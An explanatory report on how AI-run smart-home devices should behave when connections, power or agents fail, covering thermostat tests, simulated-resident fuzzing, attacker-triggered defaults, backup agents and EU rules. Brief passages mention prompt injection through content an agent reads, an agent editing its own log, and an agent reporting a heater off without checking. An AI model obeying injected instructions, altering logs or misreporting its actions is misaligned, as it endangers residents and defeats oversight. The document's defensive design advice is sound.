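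Manufacturers need to test some faults that households can't easily cause. A device that has been offline for months may be unable to reconnect because its security certificate has expired. ETSI's *TR 103 621* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, suggests credentials that stay valid longer than any expected outage. A power cut during a software update can also ruin a device, so the guide suggests storing two copies of the software.

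During each test, someone should stand by the manual controls and nobody should be depending on the equipment. Household tests should leave out burner safety controls and medical devices, which have their own rules. EEBUS equipment has its own published test cases.

A few successful tests are weak evidence against rare faults. If a default works in all of n tests, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 26% after ten tests and 1% after 300. A household's tests can reveal design mistakes, but finding rare faults takes a manufacturer's automated equipment.

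### An example with a thermostat

Suppose a frail grandmother lives in the leaky house described earlier, and it is −10°C outside. Her room is at 20°C, and the agent has just paused the heating. The room takes 62 minutes to cool to 18°C and the radiators need 50 minutes to have an effect, so the thermostat must restart the heating within 12 minutes of a fault. The margin reduces this limit to 6 minutes.

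An alert must reach her daughter within 10 minutes. The daughter needs 20 minutes to drive over, and the bedroom's electric heater needs 15 to warm the room, so help would arrive in time.

The tester works on a mild day, times the equipment and calculates what would happen at −10°C. These are the imaginary results:

| Test | Heating | Alert to the daughter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet off | Still off after 30 minutes | After 4 minutes | Fail |
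| Home network off | Restarts after 3 minutes | After 4 minutes | Pass |
| Hub off | Restarts after 3 minutes | Never | Fail |
| Mains off for 20 minutes | Restarts 1 minute after power returns | Never | Fail |
| Internet and mains off, then only the mains back | Restarts after 1 minute, then stops when the hub has restarted | Never | Fail |
| Sensor held at 20°C | Restarts when a second sensor reads 19°C | At the same time | Fail |
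| "Pause heating" arrives an hour late | Stays on | Not needed | Pass |
| Agent stopped after turning off the boiler | Still off after 30 minutes | After 4 minutes | Fail |
| Everything restored | Stays on, but at 20°C instead of the 21°C the grandmother had chosen | Not needed | Fail |

The thermostat's dial worked in every test except during the power cuts, when the boiler could not run.

Three of the failures have the same cause as in the car charger example. A script on the hub keeps resending the agent's last setting, so the thermostat never falls back to its default.

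The alerts are also all missing because the hub that sends them has no power. A server outside the house should send an alert when it stops receiving signals from the hub.

In the sensor test, the controller reacts only when the two readings differ by 1°C. At −10°C outside, the readings take 30 minutes to diverge that far, and the room would fall to 17.4°C before the radiators warmed it. Raising the default to 21°C would keep the room above 18°C and use about 3% more heat.

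Fixing the last failure requires changing the agent so that it reads the thermostat before it sends a setting. The tester then has to repeat the whole plan, because one repair may break something else.

### Language models that imitate residents

Residents also do things that no test plan includes, such as opening a window while the heating is on. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) used language models to imitate a resident while searching for unsafe combinations of device settings. Their method is a form of fuzzing, which gives a system many varied inputs to find those that make it fail.

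The researchers simulated one room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner and a window, using real weather records from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a model received the time, the temperatures, the humidity and the state of each device, and chose new settings. Every minute, a program checked ten rules, such as never running the heater and air conditioner together. The violation rate was the share of checks that failed, so if the occupant was away for a day, a window left open for 72 minutes of that time would count as 5%.

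The room's automation broke four of the ten rules when it ran without a simulated resident. Adding a simulated resident made violations of all ten more common. The most frequently broken rules required a safe temperature, a safe humidity and a closed window when everyone was out. The automation alone broke the rules most often in cold weather, while the simulated residents caused more violations in hot months, with another peak in January. A home that passes its tests in spring could therefore fail in another season.

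Li and colleagues did not compare the models with real residents, so the results don't show how often real people would cause these problems. The three models were small and dated from 2023. Some violations may have come from misreading the prompt, in which 0 meant "off" for most devices but "open" for the window.

One of the rules would also penalize a thermostat for heating an empty house to protect the pipes, which is a safe default. The rule's description requires the heater to be off when the room is too hot and nobody is home, but its formula requires the heater to be off when either is true.

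A designer could adapt the method by simulating a home that has lost its agent, with a current AI model playing the resident, and checking whether limits such as "the bedroom stays above 18°C" hold. The designer would then need to repeat each failed test on real equipment, because the simulated devices may not behave like real ones.

### Defaults that an outsider can trigger

The earlier expected-harm calculation assumes that faults happen by chance. An outsider who can cause a fault can choose the moment when the default suits them best.

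Suppose a lock opens whenever it loses its internet connection. The connection fails for ten hours a year, and a burglar tries the door once every five years. If burglars don't know about this default, an attempt coincides with an outage about once in 4,400 years. With a loss of $5,000 per burglary, the default costs an average of $1.14 a year. But if every burglar knows about it and can cut the connection, it costs an average of $1,000 a year.

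Loss of contact must therefore never unlock an entrance. Even the smoke-alarm link suggested earlier for someone who lives alone could let outsiders in, so other households should leave it out.

Holding the last state is also risky because an attacker who can time a signal cut can choose which state the device keeps. An intruder could wait until the agent unlocks the door for a delivery, then cut the signal so that the door stays unlocked. Limiting each unlocking to a few seconds, as recommended earlier, removes most of that opportunity.

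A designer can ask what someone would gain by triggering each default. Nobody gains much by making a thermostat return to 18°C, but if the default is to switch the heating off, triggering it could endanger a frail person. When an outsider can trigger a default, the designer should judge it by what would happen at the worst possible moment, not by how often outages normally happen.

Security measures can create such defaults too. If a device finds that someone has altered its software, ETSI's guide suggests a "fail-safe" mode that switches off everything except a warning light. This suits a camera, but a thermostat in this mode would leave the house without heat. The guide's other suggestions, refusing to run the altered software or returning to a known good version, are better for heating.

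### What a backup agent may do

Some homes may have a smaller model on the hub that takes over when the remote agent can't be reached. Wang and colleagues accept that this fallback may do less than the main agent, but recommend that it never gain wider permissions, skip a confirmation or act on old information. It should also keep track of who gave each instruction and protect privacy as well as the main agent does.

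If the main agent needs a resident's approval by phone to unlock the door and the phone network is down, the backup agent must keep the door locked, even if the person outside sounds like a family member. If the main agent recorded three hours ago that the house was empty, the backup has to check again before it closes the water valve. If the backup receives only a transcript of a voice command, it should not treat the speaker as a resident, because the transcript may not show that the voice came from the television.

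The backup model needs its own tests. Compressing a model to fit on a small computer can change how it behaves, so good results from the full model don't guarantee good results from the compressed one. Wang and colleagues recommend testing the local, remote, offline and fallback modes separately. A tester can give each mode the same set of forbidden requests and check that none of them operates a device. The survey found little testing of whether such prohibitions still hold after a switch between local and remote models, and it reports no attack on a household default.

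Ordinary content that an agent reads or hears can contain hostile instructions, so the limits on locks and heaters must hold even when the agent tries to break them. For the same reason, the agent must not be able to edit the hub's log.

### ETSI's standard on outages

ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (EN 303 645) is the main European standard for connected household devices. It covers door locks, hubs, appliances and home assistants, but not healthcare devices. ETSI adopted the current version in September 2024.

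The standard recommends that devices "remain operating and locally functional" when they lose the network. They should also recover cleanly after a power cut and reconnect in an orderly way, for example after a random delay. ETSI's guide gives the example of a fridge that keeps cooling while its shopping features are offline.

Under the 2024 specification, some functions should also continue during software updates. A thermostat should maintain a reasonable temperature, and a smart lock should still lock and unlock. LockState's 2017 update would not have met that expectation.

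Manufacturers follow the standard voluntarily, according to *Consumer IoT*, a page from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI). They can test their own products or use a laboratory. The provisions on outages are recommendations, but under *TS 103 701* (2021), ETSI's test specification for an earlier version of the standard, manufacturers record their reasons for not following one. ETSI expects later versions of the standard to make some recommendations mandatory.

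The recommendation that devices recover cleanly conflicts with a safe default for some appliances. Clean recovery normally means returning to the same state or a better one, but a heater that was on before a power cut should stay off afterwards. ETSI's guide treats a kitchen appliance that returns in a safe state as a justified exception, so a heater manufacturer can make the same exception and record the reason.

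### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates the security of connected hardware and software. It has been in force since 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027.

Under Danish Standards' *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, products must protect the availability of "essential and basic functions, also after an incident", and must protect commands and settings from changes the user has not authorized. Neither requirement specifies a default state. After an attack, a thermostat might comply by holding 15°C or by returning to its schedule, but only returning to the schedule would keep the family warm.

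The Act would normally cover an agent sold as software for the home, as well as a device maker's own cloud service if the device cannot work without it. It may not cover an agent that a separate company offers only as an online service.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing default states, but only for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it, so a provider that achieves resilience by other means does not need a fail-safe plan.

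An amendment postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws.

A household agent that adjusts lights, heating and locks is probably not high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but only for critical infrastructure, not a home boiler. AI could be high-risk if a manufacturer used it as a safety component in a gas appliance or medical device that needs an independent safety assessment. An agent that only signals a boiler to produce heat, while a separate burner control keeps the boiler safe, is not a safety component.

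### Who answers for a bad default

Responsibility should usually lie with whoever could have prevented the harm most easily. The table is a reasonable starting point, but it does not state the law.

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| A heater keeps running because it has no timeout or local limit | Device maker |
| An agent reports that it has turned off a heater, but never checked | Agent provider |
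| A safety thermostat and the hub share one power strip | Installer |
| Someone marks the house as empty while a grandparent is staying there | Householder |

More than one party may be at fault when an agent causes harm. If an agent turns off a frail person's heating and the thermostat has no minimum temperature, the agent's provider is responsible for the shutdown and the device maker for the missing safeguard. The installer might also be responsible for connecting a thermostat unsuitable for that household.

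Householders should be held responsible only for choices that the product made clear. A manufacturer that lets users choose a setting, such as tado°'s override duration, should explain on the same screen how that setting works during an outage. The AI Act does not impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but they may be responsible under other laws for harm to visitors or neighbors.

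The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so both a device maker and an agent's provider can be liable if a defect injures someone or damages their property. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, but normally has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The hub's log and the results of earlier tests could be important evidence.

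People who connect an open-source hub and an agent themselves take on the installer's role, and often have no company to turn to if the combination fails. Buyers of commercial products can face the same problem if the maker goes out of business and its servers shut down. They can get a good idea of what the device could still do without those servers by unplugging the internet line before the return period ends.
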